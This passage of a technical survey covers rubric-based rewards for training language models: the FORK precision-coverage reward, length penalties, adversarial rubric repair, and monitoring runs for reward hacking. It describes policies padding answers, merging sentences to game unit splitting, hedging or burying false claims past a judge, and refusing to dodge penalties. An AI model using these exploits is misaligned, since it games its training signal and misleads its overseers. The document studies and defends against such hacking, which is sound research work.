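A judge model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, dropping greetings, headings and transitions. For each criterion that the answer meets, the judge then picks out the units that justify the verdict. These units share one point of credit equally. If $m_{ji}$ is 1 when unit $i$ helps to meet criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $K_j$ units help to meet that criterion, the total credit of unit $i$ is

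$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

If B states the warning twice, each statement gets only half a point from P1. This step doesn't use the rubric's weights, so a sentence about the pharmacist earns as much credit as the warning, although the warning counts five times as much towards coverage.

Next, the judge reads the credits and sets a threshold for this answer. A unit with at least that much credit counts as necessary ($N_i = 1$). The threshold varies because, when a question calls for a list, the answer spreads one criterion over many sentences, each with little credit. The judge is also instructed to remove units that only repeat an earlier one.

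In a separate step, the judge decides whether each unit is factually correct ($C_i = 1$). One error makes the whole unit incorrect. For an answer with $n$ units,

$$\text{Prec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\, C_i$$

The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage (Cov), where a $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to coverage:

$$R_{\text{FORK}} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Cov}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec} + \text{Cov}}$$

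The published version uses only positive weights, so the warfarin rubric loses its two penalties here. Suppose the judge splits A's two sentences into four clause-length units, all necessary and correct. B has 20 units, of which 8 are necessary and correct. All of C's and D's units pass, and all of E's and F's fail.

| Answer | Precision | Coverage | FORK, β = 1 | FORK, β = 1.25 | Simple average |
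|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| B: padded and partly false | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| C: no warning | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| D: warning only | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| E: refusal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F: false reassurance only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A now scores clearly higher than B, even though no criterion mentions padding. Each additional useless sentence also lowers the score, which a yes-or-no penalty would not do. With β = 1, adding a sentence that suggests a pharmacist would raise A's score from 0.80 to 0.86. If a sentence of filler came with it, the score would be 0.79, and the addition would no longer be worthwhile.

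However, C still beats D, because coverage is still a weighted sum. FORK also counts all false sentences equally, however dangerous they are. An answer that met every criterion in eight good sentences and gave the false reassurance in a ninth would score 0.94. F scores no lower than a refusal. A designer who uses FORK for the warfarin prompt would still need a gate on P1 and a veto on N1, a combination that Ryu and colleagues did not test.

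### Results

The table compares FORK with the ordinary reward and two simpler alternatives in the medical experiment. In one, the judge compares the policy's answer with the untrained model's, considering coverage, correctness and necessity together. The other keeps FORK's formula, but the judge decides directly whether each unit is necessary.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins on RubricHub | Wins on HealthBench | Length (characters) |
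|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Comparison with the untrained model | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% | 3,584 |
| Direct question about each unit | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 63.4% | 4,312 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

FORK had a much higher win rate but 3.2 points less coverage. If all sentences are equally long, it reduced the useful text in an average answer from about 2,300 characters to 1,900, and the other text from about 6,900 to 1,700.

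With β = 1.25, coverage was 35.8, the same as with the ordinary reward, and precision was 49.0. The answers were still less than half as long as the ordinary policy's. This version also satisfied 42.9% of the absence-based criteria, compared with 37.2% after ordinary training and 40.4% before any training. Training can therefore add requested content without making the policy worse at avoiding faults.

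FORK helped accuracy less than concision. Its policy's factual correctness rating was 4.81 out of 7, well above the ordinary policy's 3.77 but no better than the untrained model's 4.90.

In science, FORK with β = 1.25 won 61.5% of comparisons on RubricHub, against 38.6% for the ordinary reward. On ResearchQA, it won 67.1% against 16.1%. However, coverage on ResearchQA fell from 64.4 to 58.9, which is a drawback if the user wants a thorough survey.

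The size of FORK's lead depends on the evaluation. Under a second set of judge instructions, FORK with β = 1 won 84.8% of the medical comparisons on RubricHub and the direct question about each unit won 84.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 24 points to 0.2. Another variant, which judged units against criteria written before training, rose from 20.7% under the first instructions to 88.6% under the second. The evidence therefore supports measuring precision in some form much more strongly than it supports FORK's particular way of deciding what is necessary. The near tie with the comparison reward is also less informative than it looks, because that policy was trained directly to beat the untrained model's answers.

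### Why a harmonic mean

With a simple average of precision and coverage, high precision makes up for low coverage, so the policy can earn more than half of the maximum reward with one safe, true sentence. For example, an answer that only suggests asking a pharmacist has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.08. It scores 0.54 on the simple average but 0.15 on the harmonic mean.

The training results confirmed this. The simple average led to slightly higher precision than FORK with β = 1 (55.3 against 53.2), but coverage was only 26.2, compared with 22.6 for the untrained model. Setting β to 2, which gives coverage much more weight, led to coverage of 35.5 and precision of 43.6, both lower than with β = 1.25.

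### What FORK depends on

Necessity is hard to judge. Ryu and colleagues compared their training judge's decisions on 40 answers with the majority verdicts of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The correlation was 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 for necessity, where the best of the five candidate judges reached 0.58. FORK therefore uses matching and a threshold instead of asking the judge directly whether content is necessary. The judge's thresholds correlated with the reference at 0.76, but the paper reports no correlation for the matching step.

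A deletion test supports the replacement. The researchers removed units from 40 answers, starting with those that FORK marked as unnecessary, and coverage barely fell until 40% of the units were gone. When they chose units using the direct question instead, coverage fell steadily. But the test is partly circular, since FORK assigns credit using the same criteria that measure coverage. It shows that the deleted units earned almost no rubric points, but users may still have needed them.

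The difference matters when a rubric is incomplete. Under FORK's instructions, a unit that earns no credit is never necessary. Suppose A added a true and useful sentence warning that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen. No criterion mentions cold remedies, so A's score would drop from 0.80 to 0.73, as if the sentence were filler. An ordinary sum would neither reward nor penalize the sentence. FORK is therefore safer with RubricHub's medical rubrics, which average about 26 criteria per prompt, than with a rubric of seven. For a short rubric, the direct question may be better, because the judge can recognize a useful point that the rubric's author left out.

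Dropping the necessity test and rewarding only true content would also reward irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward based mainly on counts of supported claims, under which a true but off-topic claim earns as much as a relevant one. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the policy won only 43.5% of comparisons with the model it started from. Adding a reward for relevance kept almost all of the gain in precision and raised the win rate to 54.4%.

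The policy could also exploit how the judge divides a response into units. Suppose 11 of B's 12 failing units are true but unneeded. If the policy joined them to the eight useful sentences with "and" or a semicolon, and the judge didn't split the longer sentences, B would have nine units, eight of them counted as necessary and correct. Its score would rise from 0.57 to 0.94 with nothing removed. False claims are harder to hide this way because one error fails the whole unit.

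This is a conjecture, since Ryu and colleagues do not report a policy doing it. When they split answers at line breaks instead of between sentences, using the direct question, answers became 34% longer (5,775 characters against 4,312) and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. One would expect this if larger units leave more room for padding, but it is not evidence that the policy moved the boundaries. A designer can check for that by tracking average unit length during training.

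### Charging for length

FORK requires the judge to split, match and fact-check every answer as well as grade it against the rubric. Limiting or penalizing length takes far less work, but it treats useful and useless sentences alike.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum answer length, which made medical answers 42% shorter, at 6,800 characters, but hardly changed their appropriateness (27.1 against 26.0). Coverage fell from 32.1 to 30.4, so the answers evidently lost useful advice along with padding. In a separate comparison, the ordinary and ProRubric policies both answered within 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answer in 83% of the medical pairs it decided. Length is therefore not the only fault of the ordinary policy's answers. But the answers produced under the halved limit were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and that test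 does not rule out that a stronger penalty would help.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) applies a length penalty to evaluation scores. OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how many points extra length earns, and now subtracts that amount. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each further 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 3.92 on its hard subset, but by only 0.20 on the physicians' consensus criteria, where extra length earns little. The correction can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, had the highest unadjusted HealthBench score of five models (64.2) and the lowest adjusted score (50.9).

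The same length penalty would be risky as a training reward. It gives shorter answers a matching bonus, so an almost empty reply gains nearly 12 points, and on hard prompts refusing could score higher than trying to answer. The penalty rate is also an average, and some additions raise the score by more than that. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding relevant material that no criterion requested raised the ordinary medical reward by 22.7 points. At HealthBench's rate, the penalty would cancel that gain only if the addition were about 3,800 characters long. The two sets of rubrics differ, so a designer should estimate the rate on the training rubrics.

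*Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a medical model trained with both positive and negative criteria, makes brevity matter only once answers are good. An answer of $L$ tokens receives a bonus of

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{L}}$$

if its rubric score reaches a cutoff taken from its group, and that cutoff is itself above a fixed quality threshold. Otherwise the bonus is zero. With rubric scores between 0 and 1, a 400-token answer gains 0.20 and a 1,600-token answer 0.10. A refusal gains nothing as long as better answers in the group set the cutoff. The text places the cutoff at the 80th percentile, but the formula computes the 20th, so it is unclear whether a fifth or four fifths of the answers qualify. Answers became shorter while HealthBench scores kept rising, though the paper does not report whether readers without a rubric preferred them.

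Some rubric rewards may need no length penalty. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rubric training shortened answers from 683 tokens to 364, though the paper cautions that a model can still take shortcuts in short answers, such as repeating a template. Developers can also tune a system to a length penalty they know about. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system of several cooperating models, reports that HealthBench Professional's length penalty outweighed the rubric gain above 5,000 characters. The developers instructed the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789. Their instructions also listed what to cut, such as preambles and filler, and what to keep, such as doses and warning signs, a distinction that a length penalty alone does not make.

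## Testing the reward before training and watching the run

A designer can find some of a reward's weaknesses before training by editing existing answers and regrading them. Others appear only when the policy starts to exploit them, so during the run the designer also needs to track measurements that training does not optimize.

### Editing answers before training

The test starts with a few hundred answers from the untrained policy. A language model makes the same kind of edit to each one, such as adding a technical term or deleting a sentence. The training judge then grades the original and edited versions under the full reward formula, including any clipping or veto. The average difference in reward is an estimate of how much a policy would gain by learning to make that edit.

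One edit should be a harmless paraphrase, to show how much the reward changes when only the wording does. The designer should also read some of the edited answers, because an edit can fail. For example, deleting one sentence does not remove an answer's main advice if the answer gives it twice.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such a test on answers to 300 clinical cases, using medical rubrics with only positive weights. The table shows the average change in reward, in points out of 100, for four of the rewards the paper compares.

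| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | One holistic score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
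| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, adding a needless test to an answer or deleting its key advice changed the reward no more than paraphrasing the answer did. An answer could therefore drop its main recommendation, name one more condition and score higher.

The holistic score and ProRubric penalized the needless test, but ProRubric gave 3.3 points for partly meeting a criterion, more than the weighted sum gave. All four rewards deducted little for losing the key advice, so a designer who saw this could add a gate on that advice before training.

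The paper repeated two of the edits in other domains, with 300 training prompts in each. The last column of the table shows how appropriateness changed after training on the weighted sum.

| Domain | Name an item | Add relevant material that no criterion requests | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
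| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

The naming edit raised the reward most in medicine, where training did the most damage. In science, it left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, compared with 37 in medicine, because science criteria tend to require a specific derivation. Even so, training lowered appropriateness more in science than in dialogue. The other edit predicted the damage no better, since it raised the reward more in writing than in dialogue or science, and writing improved with training. The test can reveal a particular loophole, but small gains on every edit do not show that a reward is safe.

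### Edits aimed at penalties

For a rubric with penalties, a designer can add the following edits. The examples use N1, the warfarin rubric's penalty on false claims.

| Edit | Example | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the fault | Add "Taking ibuprofen with food removes the bleeding risk" to answer A | The score falls by nearly the full penalty |
| Reword the fault | Write that food "may help to protect you" from bleeding | The score falls by nearly as much |
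| Bury the fault | Put the false sentence in the middle of a long, accurate passage about diet | The score falls by nearly as much |
| Replace the answer with a refusal | Use answer E | The refusal scores below a typical honest attempt |

Each edit needs its own control. The control for the buried fault is the same long passage without the false sentence, because the passage alone may earn points or trigger the padding penalty.

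The results give the detection rate $d$ for each version of the fault, and the controls give the false-alarm rate $f$. The table applies the break-even rule to a fault that gains the answer 2 points, using invented detection rates and assuming the judge flags 10% of the controls.

| Version of the fault | Detection rate | Average deduction from a 2-point penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
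| Plain | 80% | 1.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Buried | 50% | 0.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Hedged | 40% | 0.6 points | 6.7 points |

A designer who tests only the unhedged version would set the penalty at about 3 points, and the policy could still gain reward by hedging. Widening the criterion to cover hedged claims is a better first step than raising the penalty to 7, because the higher penalty would take 7 points from every wrongly flagged answer.

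The designer can also move good advice, such as the warfarin warning, below several paragraphs of background. The evidence suggests that the position of material hardly affects an ordinary reward. Across 35 medical cases in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, extra material raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points when placed at the end of the answer and by 40.3 points when placed inside it.

The incentive to refuse is strongest on the hardest prompts, so the designer should compare refusals with honest attempts on each prompt, not just on average.

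Regrading the same edits with a reference judge helps locate the cause of a problem. If both judges reward a bad edit, the rubric or the aggregation rule needs changing. If only the training judge does, the designer needs a better judge or clearer criteria.

### Searching for defects with adversarial answers

A fixed list of edits covers only the loopholes the designer has thought of. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for other loopholes, one prompt at a time, and repairs the rubric before training starts.

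In each round, an attacking model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect, and it names the defect. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer full marks and a second model confirms that the defect exists and substantially lowers the answer's quality. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria are preserved. The search lasts up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

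In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds the missing check. For the warfarin prompt, an attacker might write an answer that meets all five positive criteria but also tells the user to stop taking warfarin for a day. A judge that treats that instruction as advice, not a claim, would find neither listed fault and score the answer 12 out of 12.

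Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, with half credit for ties.

| Rubrics | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Best earlier method | 74.0% |
| Repairs based on described defects, without adversarial answers | 71.7% |
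| Repairs based on answers without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The third row resembles asking a model to criticize its own rubric. On one set of difficult chat questions, this lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because fixing imaginary defects penalizes valid answers. It is therefore worth the extra work to write an actual bad answer and confirm its defect. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

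They also trained three small policies with rubrics for 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons and narrowly missed it in the other two, which were win rates not corrected for length or style. Yang and colleagues call the corrected results indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The answer pairs in the accuracy test were not written to exploit these rubrics, so the test measures how well a rubric ranks ordinary answers, not how long it withstands a policy in training.

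All the rubrics in these experiments have equal positive weights. A designer who uses the method with unequal weights and penalties should change both of its tests. A defective answer can do harm without full marks, since answer B ties with answer A at 0.67. An attack should therefore count as successful whenever a defective answer scores at least as high as a sound one. A repair should count only if it puts the sound answer ahead. Failing one more criterion removes about a fifth of the score in a rubric with five equal criteria, but only 4% in one with 26.

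### What to measure during training

At each check, the policy answers a fixed set of prompts that training does not use. The designer records six things about the answers:

1. The reward from the training judge.
2. A reference judge's score on the same rubric, using the same formula.
3. The score on held-out criteria, which do not appear in the training rubrics.
4. The win rate against the untrained model in rubric-free comparisons.
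5. The average length.
6. How often each penalty fires under the training judge and under the reference judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked 300 prompts per field every 25 training steps. Grading 300 answers at each of 18 checks would cost about $720 at the price Plesner and colleagues recorded for Claude Opus 4.6. The first check should come early, since the medical policy's appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fell by about 20 points in the first 50 steps.

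The measurements are most useful in combination.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The training reward rises, but the reference score on the same rubric does not | The policy is earning false credit or hiding faults from the training judge |
| Both rubric scores rise, but held-out criteria and rubric-free comparisons get worse | The rubric omits something important, or the aggregation lets the policy make up for it |
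| Penalties fire less often, answers shrink and fewer positive criteria hold | The policy is saying less or refusing |
| Every quality score rises, and so does length | The answers may be better, or the judges may share a preference for length |
| The training reward stays flat from the start | Most groups may have uniform rewards, which the designer can count |

The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues match the first pattern when the judge is weak and the second when it is strong. A designer who recorded only the first two measurements would have caught the failure with the weak judge but missed the one with the strong judge.

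### Comparing penalties under two judges

When the penalty count falls, a reference judge can help show whether the policy has fixed a fault or disguised it. The invented example below shows a disguised fault, using 1,000 answers at each of two checks.

| | First check | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the fault, according to the reference judge | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, answers that the training judge flags | 160 | 60 |
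| Other answers that the training judge flags | 80 | 80 |
| Share of all answers flagged by the training judge | 24% | 14% |
| $d - f$ | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The fault is as common as before, but the training judge now catches 30% of cases instead of 80%. The training log would show the penalty firing much less often, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the policy. A 2-point penalty that used to lower a faulty answer's score by an average of 1.4 points, relative to a clean one, now lowers it by only 0.4.

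If the penalty fires less often under both judges, the policy has probably reduced the fault, although it may have switched to a similar fault or learned to hide the original from both judges. If the penalty keeps firing under the training judge but not under the reference judge, the training judge may be flagging answers that don't have the fault. If both judges find the fault in nearly every answer, the designer first needs a way to get some answers without it.

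The designer should compare two judges' verdicts answer by answer, because the judges can flag the same number of answers without flagging the same ones. A fixed set of faulty answers from before training is also not enough, because a judge's verdicts on them will stay much the same while the policy moves to wordings the set does not contain.

Measuring rare faults takes larger samples. If 2% of answers contain a fault, a sample of 300 will contain about six faulty answers, give or take two or three, so even an apparent halving of the rate between checks could be chance. The designer can pool several checks or use more prompts for the most serious penalties.

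### Limits of the reference measurements

The errors that a reference judge shares with the training judge can become more common during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of positive physician criteria on which Doubao-lite passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after it. Doubao-lite became more lenient relative to DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the policy adapted to the training judge's family.

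Rubric-free judges have different preferences, as their opposite verdicts on the long science answers showed, and those preferences depend partly on their instructions. A designer should therefore write the instructions before the run, use judges from at least two families, and decide how much detail the intended users want. Each judge should see every pair of answers in both orders, and a win should count only if the judge chooses the same answer both times.

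Held-out criteria avoid some of this subjectivity, but they still need a judge, and judges also treat length differently when scoring them. In one run, halving the maximum answer length lowered coverage by 2.8 points as judged by Doubao-lite and by 0.7 as judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the two kinds of measurement disagree, the designer has to read the answers.

### The self-internalization gap

Frequent checks with strong judges are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a measurement that needs no judge because it uses only the probabilities the policy assigns to its own answers.

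At each check, the policy sees the rubric in its system prompt and writes $K = 10$ answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then calculates how probable each answer is with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token in the two cases, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|\,K} \sum_{i,j} \left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

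where $D$ is the set of prompts and $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to prompt $i$. The gap is normally negative, since answers written with the rubric in view are less probable without it. If the two averages are −0.60 and −0.45, the gap is −0.15, and each token is about 14% less probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to write the same kind of answer from the prompt alone, the gap moves towards zero.

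In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reference panel's score on the same rubric, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the last checkpoint. The gap always peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in every run, so someone watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop. Runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

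The gap probably changes direction under a weak judge because the policy moves towards answers that fool the judge, and these differ from the answers it writes when it can read the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that the answers the policy wrote with the rubric did not get worse during training and that answer length does not explain the result.

The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because both quantities rise for most of a run. This evidence comes from a few runs, none repeated with a different random seed, on rubrics with only positive weights. With penalties, the method would also depend on whether the policy treats the faults listed in its prompt as things to avoid.

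The gap follows the reference score, so it misses the same problems. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model. It can therefore replace some of the reference grading on the training rubric, but not the held-out criteria or the rubric-free comparisons.

### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

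A language-model agent can also search the training logs for behaviors that spread because they raise the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this on six CHERRL runs. The researchers had given the judge a known bias in these runs, so they could estimate when hacking started.

In one study, researchers defined the start of hacking as the first training step where two signals, each averaged over five steps, both exceeded their thresholds. The signals were the difference between the biased and clean rewards and the share of top-scoring answers with the favored feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result as the reference step, with the earliest and latest results as a range.

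The detection agent sees the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and overall reward, but not the clean reward or the nature of the bias. It compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a habit that might be earning reward, measures how common the habit is at different steps, and narrows down when the habit began to spread. It can read answers, run statistics and write its own analysis code.

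It was compared with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that examines three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Average error in steps | Average distance outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 13 | 0 of 6 |
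| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 45 | 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 46 | 37 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 70 | 55 | 0 of 6 |
| Simple monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 72 | 57 | 3 of 6 |

The simple monitor's averages cover only the three runs in which it raised an alarm. Three of the detectors used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, but got very different results, so the search procedure matters as well as the model. Showing the simple monitor the rewards did not help. The specialized agent cost about five cents per run.

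The agent was better at detecting when the behavior changed than at identifying what had changed. With Qwen3.5-397B, it located the start of a self-praise habit to within one step but described the habit as a format template. People should therefore use its alarm to find the relevant answers, not to decide what is wrong with them.

All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure false alarms. Each run also had a single artificial bias, often towards recognizable phrases, and the agent examined the logs after training. A subtle factual error or several simultaneous habits would be harder to find. A spreading habit is also not necessarily a fault, since a policy that learns to warn about drug interactions will repeat those warnings too.

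A person can follow the same procedure without the agent by picking a suspicious habit from recent high-scoring answers, counting it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading more closely around the point where the count starts to rise. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is not enough. An early version of the agent did that and placed the start of one habit at step 631, when the reference was step 116.

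### When to stop

The designer should set stopping rules before the run, because a rising training reward makes it tempting to explain away other warnings. A reasonable set would pause training in any of these cases:

- The reference score on the training rubric has not reached a new high for four checks, while the training reward has kept rising.
- Held-out criteria or rubric-free comparisons have become clearly worse at two checks in a row.
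- The training judge's $d - f$ for a serious fault has dropped below the level that the break-even rule requires.

The numbers are starting points, not experimental results, and they have to allow for sampling error. With 300 decided comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a drop from 50% to 46% at one check is weak evidence of a real decline.

A peak in the scores is visible only after it has passed, so the designer needs to save the policy at every check and go back to the version that scored highest. The designer should then evaluate that version on new prompts, because the best of 18 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

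Stopping early helps only if an earlier checkpoint was good enough. In the repeated medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under ProRubric fell from 55.8 to 50.3 by step 50, the first saved checkpoint, and then to 35.3 by step 300. Going back to step 50 would have avoided most of that loss, though coverage would probably have been lower. With the weighted sum, most of the drop in appropriateness had already happened by step 50, so the designer would have had to change the reward and restart training.

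## Changing the rubric while training runs

Restarting a run with a better reward is expensive, so several methods change the rubric during training. A fixed rubric has two weaknesses. Its writers had in mind answers they had seen or could imagine, but training moves the policy towards answers they never saw. It also distinguishes answers less well as they improve. Suppose two answers to the warfarin question meet all five positive criteria without a listed fault, but only one tells a user who has already taken ibuprofen what to do. Both score 1, so the policy learns nothing from the difference. If most answers in a group score near the top, the judge's errors may account for much of the remaining spread in scores.

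### Why errors among the best answers cost most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why this second weakness matters. They give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a true quality $r^\star$ and assume that the rubric score is some function of it, $r = f(r^\star)$. Training maximizes the expected rubric score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$. The exact solution is

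$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization.

They then measure true quality by rank, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of the starting policy's answers. Rubric scores also spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the rubric's errors can only reorder the answers. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends on $\beta$ alone, and the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

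$$W = \int_0^1 q(s)\,\omega(s)\,ds, \qquad \omega(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

where $q(s)$ is the true quality of answers with rubric score $s$, and $\omega(s)$ is the weight that those answers carry. The weight grows exponentially with the score. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%.

The formula gives these win rates for three rubrics:

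| Rubric's ranking | Weak optimization (β = 1, KL = 0.04) | Strong optimization (β = 0.1, KL = 1.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Early in training, the three rubrics give almost the same results. Later, errors among the best half of answers eliminate most of the gain, while errors among the worst half still do no harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude from similar calculations that correctly ranking only the best 10% of answers brings the win rate close to the optimum at moderate KL.

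The weight in the formula depends on the rubric score, not on true quality, so the answers that matter are the ones the rubric ranks highest, even if they are bad. A penalty that moves padded answers out of the top ranks can help as much as a criterion that separates two excellent answers.

The assumptions also leave out much of what goes wrong with rubrics. Under them, there are no ties and equally good answers get equal scores, so a stock phrase cannot earn extra reward by itself. The theorem shows where ranking errors do the most harm, but not how often they occur.

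Zhang and colleagues compared rubric scores with GPT-4.1's preferences. The rubrics gave the preferred answer the higher score in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as errors. To improve the rubrics, they had a model compare the two highest-scoring answers from a pool written by strong models and add criteria that separated the two, then repeat the process. This raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 47.9%. A medical policy trained on the refined rubrics scored 0.351 on HealthBench, compared with 0.300 with the original ones. In longer runs, its scores still fell eventually, but much later than with the original rubrics.

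All of this refinement took place before training and used other models' answers. It prepares a rubric for better answers but cannot correct for an exploit that appears only in the policy's answers.

### New criteria from pairs of answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes OnlineRubrics, which compares the policy's answers with those of an earlier policy. At each training step, the method does the following for each prompt:

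1. The current policy and a control policy each write eight answers. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, reads each pair along with the existing rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric misses, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into criteria with positive weights.
3. A second prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
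4. The judge grades the answers on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The paper's proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. It shows that the error in the policy update is at most a constant times the total weight of the omitted criteria. Adding a criterion lowers this bound only if it is one of the true criteria and has the right weight, and the proof guarantees neither.

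The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on human-written rubrics, some of which had true negative weights. The table shows win rates for instruction-following. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
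| New criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, untrained model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing pairs of answers worked better than reading one answer at a time. But the 25-point gain over the untrained model on AlpacaEval shrinks to about 2 points after the length correction, so much of the gain may come from longer answers.

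In the medical test by Ryu and colleagues, OnlineRubrics won only 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, not much more than the ordinary weighted sum. Several differences could explain the gap between this result and the original one. Ryu and colleagues used model-written rubrics and told their judge to favor accuracy over length, while the original judge had instructions to ignore length but consider depth and level of detail.

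The method can reward an answer for avoiding a fault, but most of the criteria it adds in the published chemistry example reward more content, such as a purification strategy, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up production.

### Penalties for faults in the policy's own answers

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) also added penalties to the rubric during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long, cited reports. For most prompts, a language model first writes a permanent set of criteria from search results. At each training step, GPT-4.1 then reads all the policy's answers to a prompt and proposes one to five more criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths missing from the rubric, and negative ones describe faults, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look precise.

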